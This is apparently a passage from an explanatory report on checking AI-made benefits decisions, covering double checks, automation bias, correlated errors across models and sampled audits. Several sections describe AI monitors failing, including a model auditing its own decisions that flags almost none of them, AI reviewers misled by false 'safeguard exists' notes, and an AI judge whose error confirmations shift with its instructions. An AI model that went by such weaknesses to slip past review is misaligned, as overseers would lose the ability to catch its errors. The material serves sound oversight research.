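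Screening teams often deal with this by using one rule for abstracts and another for full papers. In the reviews examined in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, one reviewer's vote was enough to keep an abstract. Once the reviewers had read the full papers, they settled disagreements by consensus or asked a third person. This is sensible because keeping an irrelevant abstract only adds one more paper to read, whereas a discarded study may never be looked at again.

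How much a second screener adds varies widely. According to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, single screeners in earlier studies missed a median of 5% of relevant studies, with a range of 0 to 58%. Missed studies don't always change a review's conclusions. One team found that single screening left the conclusions unchanged, while another found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

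### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals have required nurses to double-check medicines for decades, but the second check looks much less effective there. In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent check for most medicines and set out each step. The nurses were not supposed to tell each other the details beforehand. Observers recorded each dose, and a reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked compared the observations with the patients' charts.

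The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check of 36 of these (1.0%) and a primed check of 3,296 (92.5%). The other 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. Doses with a double check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing.

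After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers found that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (odds ratio 0.89), but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The double checks made no significant difference to the potential severity of errors either.

This is a disappointing result for a procedure that took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes per dose, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital. But the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because the comparison group contained only 231 doses, some of which had a partial check. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because nurses so rarely made them.

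The double check was optional for another 1,577 doses. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and these had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95.

A check may work when a nurse asks for it but fail when a policy requires it. A plausible reason is that a nurse who is unsure about a dose can ask a colleague a specific question, and the colleague knows that there may be a real problem. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to choose a double check, which fits this explanation.

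Selection could also produce the difference. Nurses were more likely to choose a double check after 6 p.m. and when they weren't multitasking. If they had more time and fewer distractions, they might have made fewer errors without any help. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics, including multitasking and experience, but they couldn't adjust for how conscientious a nurse was. Conscientious nurses probably ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. Inexperience presumably has the opposite effect, since new nurses ought to make more errors.

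The gap between the two odds ratios, 0.89 and 0.71, may also be due to chance. Their intervals overlap widely, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly 30% of the time. So the study gives some reason to let reviewers ask for a second opinion, but not a good reason to abolish mandatory checks.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that their 13 studies provided too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. They rated only three of the studies as good. One of those linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, the nursing simulation, by their assessment, found no significant effect, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

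The largest trial in the review, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards that either alternated between single and double checks or used double checks throughout. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The rate was 29% lower with double checks, but that amounts to about one error prevented per 1,160 doses. The researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors, and error rates fell on all the wards during the trial. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) notes that the researchers themselves questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

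Another trial compared insulin injections with and without a double check, but it measured errors differently in the two groups. The researchers searched medical records for errors in the single-check group, but relied on nurses to report their own errors anonymously in the double-check group. People tend to report fewer errors than a search of the records would find, so double-checking would have looked better even if it did nothing.

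A more recent study has a similar problem. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found missed doses in 11 of 260 prescriptions with a recorded double check and in 27 of 192 without one. The risk was 70% lower with a double check (a risk ratio of 0.30), although the paper mistakenly reports a 30% reduction. But the researchers identified both the double checks and the missed doses from nurses' records. A nurse who keeps careful records will stamp the double check and tick off every dose, so better record-keeping could explain much of the difference.

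The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient safety organisation, accepts that good studies are lacking. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* still recommends independent checks, provided that hospitals use them judiciously. ISMP disagrees with Koyama and colleagues less than it may seem, because they found little evidence for or against independent checks, and ISMP isn't defending the primed checks that nurses in Sydney made.

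Using double checks judiciously would mean reserving them for the more dangerous drugs, as an office would reserve second review for high-consequence decisions. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double checks had only 1.65 times the odds, which was not a significant difference. If checking fewer drugs caused the extra errors, checking none should have caused even more. The units that checked selectively probably differed in some other way, such as their size or willingness to report errors.

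### Relying on the other person

Nurses sometimes make primed checks even when the policy clearly asks for independent ones. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that the reasons were mostly practical, such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free second nurse. Some nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals require checks in higher-risk situations and provide the staff and space to carry them out.

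Even a check that takes place may be superficial. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check procedure. They checked the dosage more often than any other item, but only 48% of them checked it.

Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful. When people share a task, they tend to feel less responsible for it (*diffusion of responsibility*) and put less effort into it (*social loafing*). The first reviewer may expect somebody to catch any mistakes later, while the second may assume that a colleague has already caught them.

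Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals and found strong faith in double-checking alongside clear signs of this problem. About 92% thought the extra safety justified the resources. Yet 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check, and 28% called the check a superficial routine in everyday practice. About 30% said that certain colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% admitted to sometimes doing so themselves. The survey also found that 95% were reassured to know a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they prepared. That reassurance may be good for nurses, but people also relax when they expect someone else to check their work.

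Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality, made the classic case against double inspection in *Out of the Crisis*. He argued that 200% inspection, in which two inspectors check every item, is usually less reliable than 100% inspection because each inspector relies on the other. An inspector told him about a critical part that needed five signatures. Whoever signed first inspected the part, and the others signed because they assumed it had been inspected. Deming also described a printing firm whose staff read every proof 11 times and still produced work full of errors, because each reader counted on the other ten.

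These are anecdotes, and Deming's claim that two inspections are worse than one sounds too strong. If the second inspector merely signs, the result should be worse than a single inspection only if the first inspector also becomes less careful. In the model, a moderate loss of care is enough when reviewers copy each other half the time (r = 0.5). A single reviewer misses 20% of errors, and two reviewers together miss more than that once each one's own miss rate rises above about 31%. If they never copy each other (r = 0), the threshold is about 45%.

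Weak evidence suggests that people are more careful when they work alone. Schwappach and colleagues describe a hospital that replaced double checks with single ones. Nurses had strongly opposed the change, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and felt more accountable for the medicines they gave. These are the nurses' impressions, and they don't show that the nurses made fewer errors.

Deming allowed exceptions to his objection to mass inspection. Baudin (2012) points out in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that they included calculations and other paperwork in a bank, where Deming considered mistakes inevitable but intolerable. A decision to stop somebody's benefits fits that description fairly well. The difficulty with the five signatures was that an inspector could sign without looking at the part. A benefits office could make this harder by asking each reviewer to work out the claimant's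 weekly income from the original documents and enter the figure before seeing anyone else's. Reviewers would then have to open the file, which they could skip if they only had to approve a colleague's figure.

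## Errors that reviewers share when they all start from an AI's answer

Two reviewers who have both seen the AI's decision don't provide independent checks, even if the office hides the first reviewer's verdict from the second. Suppose the AI records a claimant's weekly income as £400 when it is £140. Both reviewers open the file with £400 already on the screen, so they start from the same wrong figure.

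That figure acts as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A reviewer who expects to find £400 then tends to discount evidence against it, for example by assuming that a claimant whose bank statement shows smaller deposits must have a second account. When both reviewers approve the decision, their manager may take the agreement as confirmation, even though only the AI arrived at £400 and the reviewers just didn't reject it.

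Starting from the AI's answer raises each reviewer's miss rate. It also makes reviewers miss the same errors, because some wrong answers are more believable than others. Suppose each reviewer would miss 20% of errors without seeing the AI's answer, so that two independent reviewers would both miss 4%. Suppose also that half of the AI's errors are plausible, and that reviewers who see its answer miss 50% of the plausible errors and 10% of the implausible ones. Each reviewer now misses 30% overall, and both miss 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 13%. Of the 520 benefits the AI wrongly stops in a year, both reviewers would miss about 68 instead of 21. Slightly more than half of that increase comes from the higher individual miss rates. The rest comes from the reviewers' tendency to miss the same errors, even though the correlation between their misses is only about 0.2.

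### Closer agreement on a worse answer

Pathologists often estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because a genetic test can miss the tumour's DNA if the share is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with a prediction from a real AI model. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

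The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. It also strongly influenced the final estimates, which were close to a weighted average of the expert's own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's prediction (0.44). With the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

Suppose the true share is 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and two pathologists working alone would estimate 18% and 24%. If each averages their own estimate with the AI's, they say 29% and 32%. Their answers are now three points apart instead of six, so they look more reliable. But both are above the 25% that one kind of DNA sequencing requires, so both pathologists wrongly judge the sample suitable.

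Rosbach and colleagues found that in 38 of 560 judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold crossed to the wrong side in line with the AI. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. There were 19 harmful crossings with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 points compared with 19.

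The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anybody, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But no group repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25% anyway. The AI may therefore not have caused all 38 changes.

Agreement with the AI can also make a person surer of their own mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier pathology experiment in which the AI's answer sometimes matched an expert's own wrong estimate and reinforced the error. The researchers called this *false confirmation*.

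### Which wrong answers people accept

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of automation bias. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors of the kinds that real language models had made on the same task.

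Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. If two reviewers missed errors of each type independently, both would miss about 3% of the digit errors and 48% of the definition errors. A second reviewer of the same sort would therefore catch the smallest share of the first reviewer's misses on definition errors, the type the first reviewer misses most often.

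Nobody in this experiment worked without the AI's suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from them. The definition errors may simply have been hard to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises that people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort, but the effect was small. Participants who had to type the right figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. Attitudes made a clearer difference, and people with favourable views of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect, and neither did starting the task with three wrong suggestions in a row.

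Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among reviewers who saw the same suggestions can overstate quality. They cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels and more random when people labelled from scratch.

Experts doing familiar work seem less susceptible to automation bias than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Experts can still be misled, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on 27 radiologists in which the most experienced readers rated about 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

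People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a benefits office, these two mistakes don't offset each other, because wrongly stopping someone's benefits does more harm than a false alarm.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

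A common remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this remedy on 48 participants, whom it describes as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy to 90% for the first ten recordings, then to 60%, 50% and 0% for each following set of ten.

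Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block the group that answered first did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. That gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had also paired each sound in this block with a picture of a different recording. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

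Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers had dropped by the third block, but trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to question their own judgement.

These results are evidence against letting people answer first and then revise, which is how many organisations would implement the remedy. The first answers could still be used, since their accuracy did not fall significantly as the AI deteriorated, and from the second block on, people were less accurate with the AI's advice than without it. If the procedure had locked the first answer and sent every disagreement with the AI to a third person, it would have kept the information that participants discarded when they revised, but the third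 person would have had many disagreements to settle.

### Two people watching one machine

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s, using a simplified flight simulator. Students kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and a computer aid announced events that needed a response. *Automation*, a final report by Skitka on this work, first establishes that the aid caused errors. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

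The next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a crewmate would help. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. One-person and two-person crews did not differ significantly on either measure. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also reported this result. If one student misses 31% of the unannounced events and a second student's misses are independent, both would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. An experiment of this size should have detected a benefit that large, but it could have missed a smaller one.

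The study was an imperfect test of a second reviewer because only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to work through. A parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Students who learned about the two types of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. This may be because people already believe they are checking.

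### An AI as the second reviewer

An understaffed office may use AI for the second review. The cheapest way is to have the model check its own decision, which seems nearly useless. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which an AI system allocated scarce hospital beds. In one version, a single call to the model assessed the patients, allocated the bed and audited the decision. In the other, nine agents divided the work, and the auditors had no part in the decisions they checked. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

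The self-auditing model flagged well under 1% of decisions under each of five policies, such as not discriminating and not inventing facts. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy.

A higher flag rate doesn't necessarily mean that an auditor is better at catching errors. An auditor that flagged 62% of decisions at random would flag 62% of both the bad decisions and the good ones. To judge the auditor, we need to know how many violations and how many acceptable decisions it flagged.

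Arslan reports how often the auditors in the simulation caught discrimination, but not how often they raised false alarms about it. The simulation used pairs of patients who were clinically identical but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, and counted a different outcome for the two as bias. When the auditors had enough capacity to review everything, they caught 81.6% of the biased outcomes. Dividing the work among nine agents did not significantly reduce bias, which occurred in 6.1% of pairs with nine agents and 6.9% with one.

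When Arslan limited the auditors to one review per time step, they reviewed only 65.6% of the biased cases. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first, meaning refusals and decisions whose reasoning mentioned a protected attribute, raised this to 91.7%. The share of biased outcomes the auditors caught rose from 56.2% (18 of 32) to 79.2% (19 of 24), but the samples were small and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

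A separate AI reviewer can also be primed, as a person can. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automated analysis tool. When a note falsely stated that a safeguard existed, the models missed more real flaws. They were much more likely to dispute a false alarm than a false assurance. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably fix this, and having them check each claim separately clearly helped only one of the two models tested. So a note in a benefits file reading "income verified" may harm an AI's second review more than one reading "income unclear".

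### Why rival models make the same mistakes

A model from a different developer may not give an independent opinion, because developers train their models on much of the same internet text, fine-tune them in similar ways and use similar architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and offers these three explanations. Those figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so even good forecasters' errors will be correlated.

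Questions with known answers provide better evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce 33%. People would presumably exceed 33% too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The more worrying result is that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An office that replaces both its AI systems with better ones may get fewer errors overall, but the second system could catch a smaller share of the first's remaining errors.

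In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different design would reduce shared errors. They studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. For 84 of Jev's most confident errors, they checked how three conventional language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had judged the same items. The other models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Human graders had disagreed with one another on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

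### Making the checks more independent

The most direct improvement is to withhold the AI's answer as well as the colleague's, and have software compare the reviewer's own figure of £140 with the AI's £400. The error then goes unnoticed only if the reviewer reaches the same wrong figure, which is unlikely unless the documents are misleading. This works less well for a bare yes-or-no verdict, because two people can easily reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons. Working out an answer independently also takes longer than reading a drafted decision.

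Reviewers can also share errors if they both rely on the AI's summary of a file. Neither can notice what the summary left out, even if they never see the AI's decision. One of them could work from the original documents instead, or from a source the AI did not use, such as the employer's payroll records. A separate source would also let the reviewer catch some errors that start in the claimant's file.

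Using different kinds of reviewer may reduce shared errors, since a caseworker and a simple program that recalculates the payment will often fail for different reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch's results are a reason to test this before relying on it. Pairing a person with an AI, or a reviewer who likes AI with one who doesn't, should be tested first too.

### Counting shared misses with planted errors

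An office can measure how independent its reviewers are by planting errors whose answers it already knows. Unlike the estimate based on the overlap between two reviewers' catches, this method counts the errors that both of them miss. Suppose the office plants 200 wrong decisions among its files to stop benefits, sends each to two reviewers and gets these results:

| | Second reviewer catches | Second reviewer misses | Total |
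|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches | 106 | 34 | 140 |
| First reviewer misses | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Each reviewer misses 30% of the 200 planted errors. If their misses were independent, they would have 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18 misses in common on average, but they have 26. An overlap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At five planted errors a week, the test takes 40 weeks and about 67 hours of reviewers' time.

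To find out how much of the problem comes from the AI's answer, the office can show that answer in a random half of the planted files and hide it in the other half. This takes more files, roughly 300 in each half to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 30% from one of 20%.

The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. If an office planted only wrong digits and got results like those of Beck and colleagues, it would conclude that its reviewers catch 82% of errors, even though they catch 31% of errors that involve a misapplied rule. The office can sensibly copy errors found in earlier audits, although this leaves out errors that no auditor has noticed. Somebody must also withdraw each planted file before it takes effect, or the test will stop a real household's benefits.

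The same test works for AI reviewers, but the office should also include decisions it knows to be correct, because an AI that flags every file would catch all 200 planted errors.

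## What a sampled audit can and cannot detect

A benefits office that uses second review for its 500 stopped benefits still has 9,500 low-consequence decisions a week. If it audits a random 5% of them, auditors read 475 files, which takes about 79 hours. On average, the sample contains 9.5 of the week's 190 errors. If auditors miss a fifth of those, they find 7.6, and about 182 of the week's errors remain. The audit removes 4% of the low-consequence errors and takes almost as long as reviewing every stopped benefit once.

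More careful auditors wouldn't help much, because even perfect ones would find only 9.5 errors on average. On average, the share of errors found by auditing a random sample can't exceed the share of decisions sampled.

Sampling is an even weaker filter when errors are very rare. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, describes a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with three defects in its last million parts. Without inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6% chance of having no defects. Inspecting 260 parts raises this to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9%.

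### Mood's theorem

In 1943, Alexander Mood proved that when errors occur independently and at a constant rate, the number found in a sample doesn't help predict the number in the unread files. Under those conditions, if auditors find 20 errors in a week instead of the usual seven or eight, they have no reason to expect more errors than usual in the files they didn't read, so the sample can't identify which weeks need a closer look.

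Suppose the AI makes N decisions, each with the same probability p of being wrong, and auditors read n of them at random. Because the errors are independent, the chance of finding r errors in the sample and s errors in the rest is a simple product:

P(r in the sample and s in the rest) = P(r errors in n decisions) × P(s errors in N − n decisions)

The second factor doesn't contain r, so knowing r doesn't change the probabilities for s. At an error rate of 2%, the expected number of errors in the 9,025 unread files is 0.02 × 9,025 = 180.5, whether the sample contained no errors or 20. Similarly, if we already know a coin is fair, an unusual number of heads in 475 tosses doesn't change the probabilities for the next 9,025.

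Even so, a sample provides some information about the lot it came from, because the lot includes the sample. Once auditors have counted r errors, the expected total is r + (N − n)p, which rises with r. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, showed that two writers in the magazine *Quality Australia* had concluded otherwise because they confused the lot with the remainder. The variance of the estimated total falls by only n/N, which is 5% for the benefits office, and it falls only because auditors have now counted the errors in 5% of the files.

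Barnett agreed with Mood that, in a stable process, a bad sample is no reason to inspect the remainder. The extra inspection would find errors at the normal rate.

The theorem assumes that p is constant, and this assumption often fails for AI systems. If the developer updates the model or the office redesigns a form, the error rate can jump for every decision affected. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of decisions in most weeks but in 10% of them in an occasional bad week. An auditor who finds 30 errors in 475 files can be almost certain that this is a bad week. The unread files then contain about 900 more errors, which may well be worth looking for.

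So a sample is useful for estimating the rate, especially when the rate may have changed. Hald (1978) made the same point about factories in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*. He assumed that a process normally runs at a known and acceptable quality but sooner or later goes out of control until somebody notices. If it never went out of control, he wrote, the producer should accept every lot without inspection. The producer bears the cost of sampling, including the cost of rejecting some normal lots by chance, to protect against an occasional terrible lot.

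### The chance of finding a rare error

An audit can also reveal a type of error that nobody knew about. Finding it once may be enough, because the office can then look for the cause and search its records for similar cases.

If a type of error occurs in a fraction p of decisions, one random check fails to find it with probability 1 − p. All n checks fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

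If an error occurs once in 1,000 decisions, a weekly audit of 475 decisions has a 1 − 0.999⁴⁷⁵ = 38% chance of including at least one instance. If auditors miss a fifth of errors, the probability p that a single check finds one falls from 0.001 to 0.0008, and the weekly chance of finding at least one falls to 32%. At that rate, the office takes about three weeks on average to find its first example and needs eight weekly audits for a 95% chance of finding one. Over those eight weeks, the AI will have made the error about 76 times.

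Auditors will often find no errors. By the *rule of three*, if they find none in n checks, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. The rule follows from the formula above. The bound is the error rate p at which a sample would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3.

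After 475 checks that find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/475 = 0.63%, or 60 errors a week among the 9,500 decisions. If the auditors miss a fifth of errors, the limit rises to 0.79%, or 75 errors a week. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are wrong, the same auditors would need 3,750 checks with no errors found, which would take 625 hours.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect seem more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the limit is 1%, even if the true risk is one in a million.

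Both formulas depend on the number of checks and not on the size of the workload, which is a reason to be suspicious of audit targets set as percentages. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review drops from 10% to 5%. The article describes this as weaker human oversight, and argues that an audit percentage means little unless you know what the decisions are.

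The second point is right, but the first is only partly right. The insurer's reviewers now check 250 decisions instead of 100, so they measure the error rate more precisely. If they find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 3% to 1.2%. But the upper limit on the number of errors rises from 30 (3% of 1,000 decisions) to 60 (1.2% of 5,000), so the insurer can rule out less total harm.

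### Noticing that the error rate has doubled

If the AI's error rate among low-consequence decisions doubles from 2% to 4%, the auditors should find 15.2 errors a week on average, up from 7.6. The increase is harder to notice because the count varies by chance. In about 96% of normal weeks, it falls between 3 and 13. After adjusting for the errors that auditors miss, the office would estimate an error rate between 0.8% and 3.4% in those weeks, even though the true rate is 2%.

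The office therefore has to choose how many errors should trigger an investigation. If it investigates at 13 or more errors, it will have a false alarm in 4.5% of normal weeks, or about twice a year. If the error rate doubles, the office has a 75% chance of investigating in the first week and a 94% chance of doing so within two weeks. If it investigates only at 15 or more, false alarms fall to about one every two years, but the chance of noticing the change in the first week falls to 56%.

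A change that affects only some decisions is much harder to detect. Suppose the error rate doubles for one type of form that accounts for a tenth of the decisions. The expected error count rises only from 7.6 to 8.4, and the chance of 13 or more errors rises from 4.5% to about 8%. The total would probably look normal for months. Auditors are more likely to detect the change if they record the form type and cause of each error, and the office looks for repeated causes as well as a high total.

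A weekly threshold also ignores earlier weeks. Twelve errors three weeks in a row would never trigger the alarm at 13, yet at the normal rate the chance of three consecutive weeks with at least 12 errors is less than one in 1,000. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, combines results across weeks. Each week the office subtracts a reference value, such as 11, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. The total can therefore build up over a run of slightly bad weeks until it triggers an alarm.

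These charts have been used to monitor surgeons' results. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose using the charts to monitor "AI judges", models that grade another AI's output, such as the notes it drafts after a medical appointment. Their chart would track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases.

The error count can change because the auditor has changed, even if the system under audit hasn't, and this is a particular danger when the auditor is an AI. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend rescoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to see whether the judge has changed. The fixed set can't show whether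 the judge is still accurate for current patients, so clinicians also need to review fresh cases. The benefits office could use planted errors to check whether its human auditors have changed.

### The operating characteristic curve

An office that investigates after 13 errors in 475 checks is following an *acceptance sampling* plan. Such a plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the largest number of defects that inspectors will tolerate in a sample. Here n is 475 and c is 12. A plan's *operating characteristic curve* gives the probability of accepting a lot for every possible defect rate:

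P(accept) = P(0 defects) + P(1 defect) + … + P(c defects)

Each term is the probability of that many defects in n independent checks. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates the curve for a small plan that allows up to three defects in 52 checks. The table compares that plan with the office's. NIST's figures assume that inspectors never miss a defect, while the office's allow for auditors who miss a fifth of errors.

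| True error rate | Chance of acceptance, 52 checks, up to 3 errors | Chance of acceptance, 475 checks, up to 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 95% |
| 3% | 93.0% | 65% |
| 4% | 84.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 6% |
| 10% | 22.3% | Under 0.1% |

With 52 checks, the office would accept about 85% of weeks in which the error rate had doubled to 4%. A perfect plan would accept every week below some error rate and reject every week above it, so its curve would drop vertically at that rate. Larger samples come closer to this.

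To design a plan, an organisation usually picks two points on the curve. One is a low error rate at which it wants to accept the work almost always, and the chance of wrongly rejecting such work is the *producer's risk*. The other is a higher error rate at which it wants to accept the work only rarely, and the chance of accepting such work is the *consumer's risk*. The closer together the two rates are, the more checks the plan needs. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter that applies the method to billing records and other paperwork as well as parts, gives an example with lots of 500 items. A plan that accepts lots with 5% defects about 95% of the time and lots with 15% defects about 20% of the time needs 51 checks. If the higher rate is 8% instead of 15%, the plan needs 226 checks, nearly half the lot.

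Inspectors can save effort by taking a second sample only when the first is ambiguous. In another example from the chapter, they would need to check 134 items from a lot of 1,000. They can get almost the same protection by first checking 88, then accepting the lot if at most one is defective or rejecting it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, they check another 88. On average they check fewer than 134 items, and they save the most when the lot is clearly good or clearly bad.

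A plan will rarely reject lots at its good rate, known as the *acceptable quality limit*, so the limit protects the supplier. People often misread it as a promise that accepted lots will be at least that good. According to Michel Baudin's blog, a plan with a limit of 1% may pass half of the lots with 10% defects. An office that tells the public it "audits to a 1% standard" could therefore have a much higher error rate.

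Dodge and Romig's rule that inspectors check every item in a rejected lot is called *rectifying inspection*. In NIST's example, lots of 10,000 items arrive with 6% defective, and the average defect rate after inspection is 3.7%. Under this plan, the average is never higher than that, whatever the quality of the incoming lots.

That guarantee holds, but sampling contributes little to it. At a constant 6% defect rate, inspectors check an average of 3,836 items per lot, or 38%, and remove 38% of the defects. They would remove as many if they ignored the samples and checked a random 38% of every lot. This is Mood's theorem again, because the rejected lots are no worse than the others apart from the defects in the samples. The plan does better than random checking only if quality varies from lot to lot, because then the extra checking goes to lots that really are worse. Deming concluded that a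 buyer with a stable supplier should inspect everything or nothing, depending on the costs.

For the benefits office, a full review after each alarm would take another 1,504 hours. With about two false alarms a year, the office would spend about 3,000 hours a year on false alarms. A better first step is to read the 13 or more errors together. If nine of them involve the same form, staff can review only the decisions that used it.

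### Choosing cases by risk

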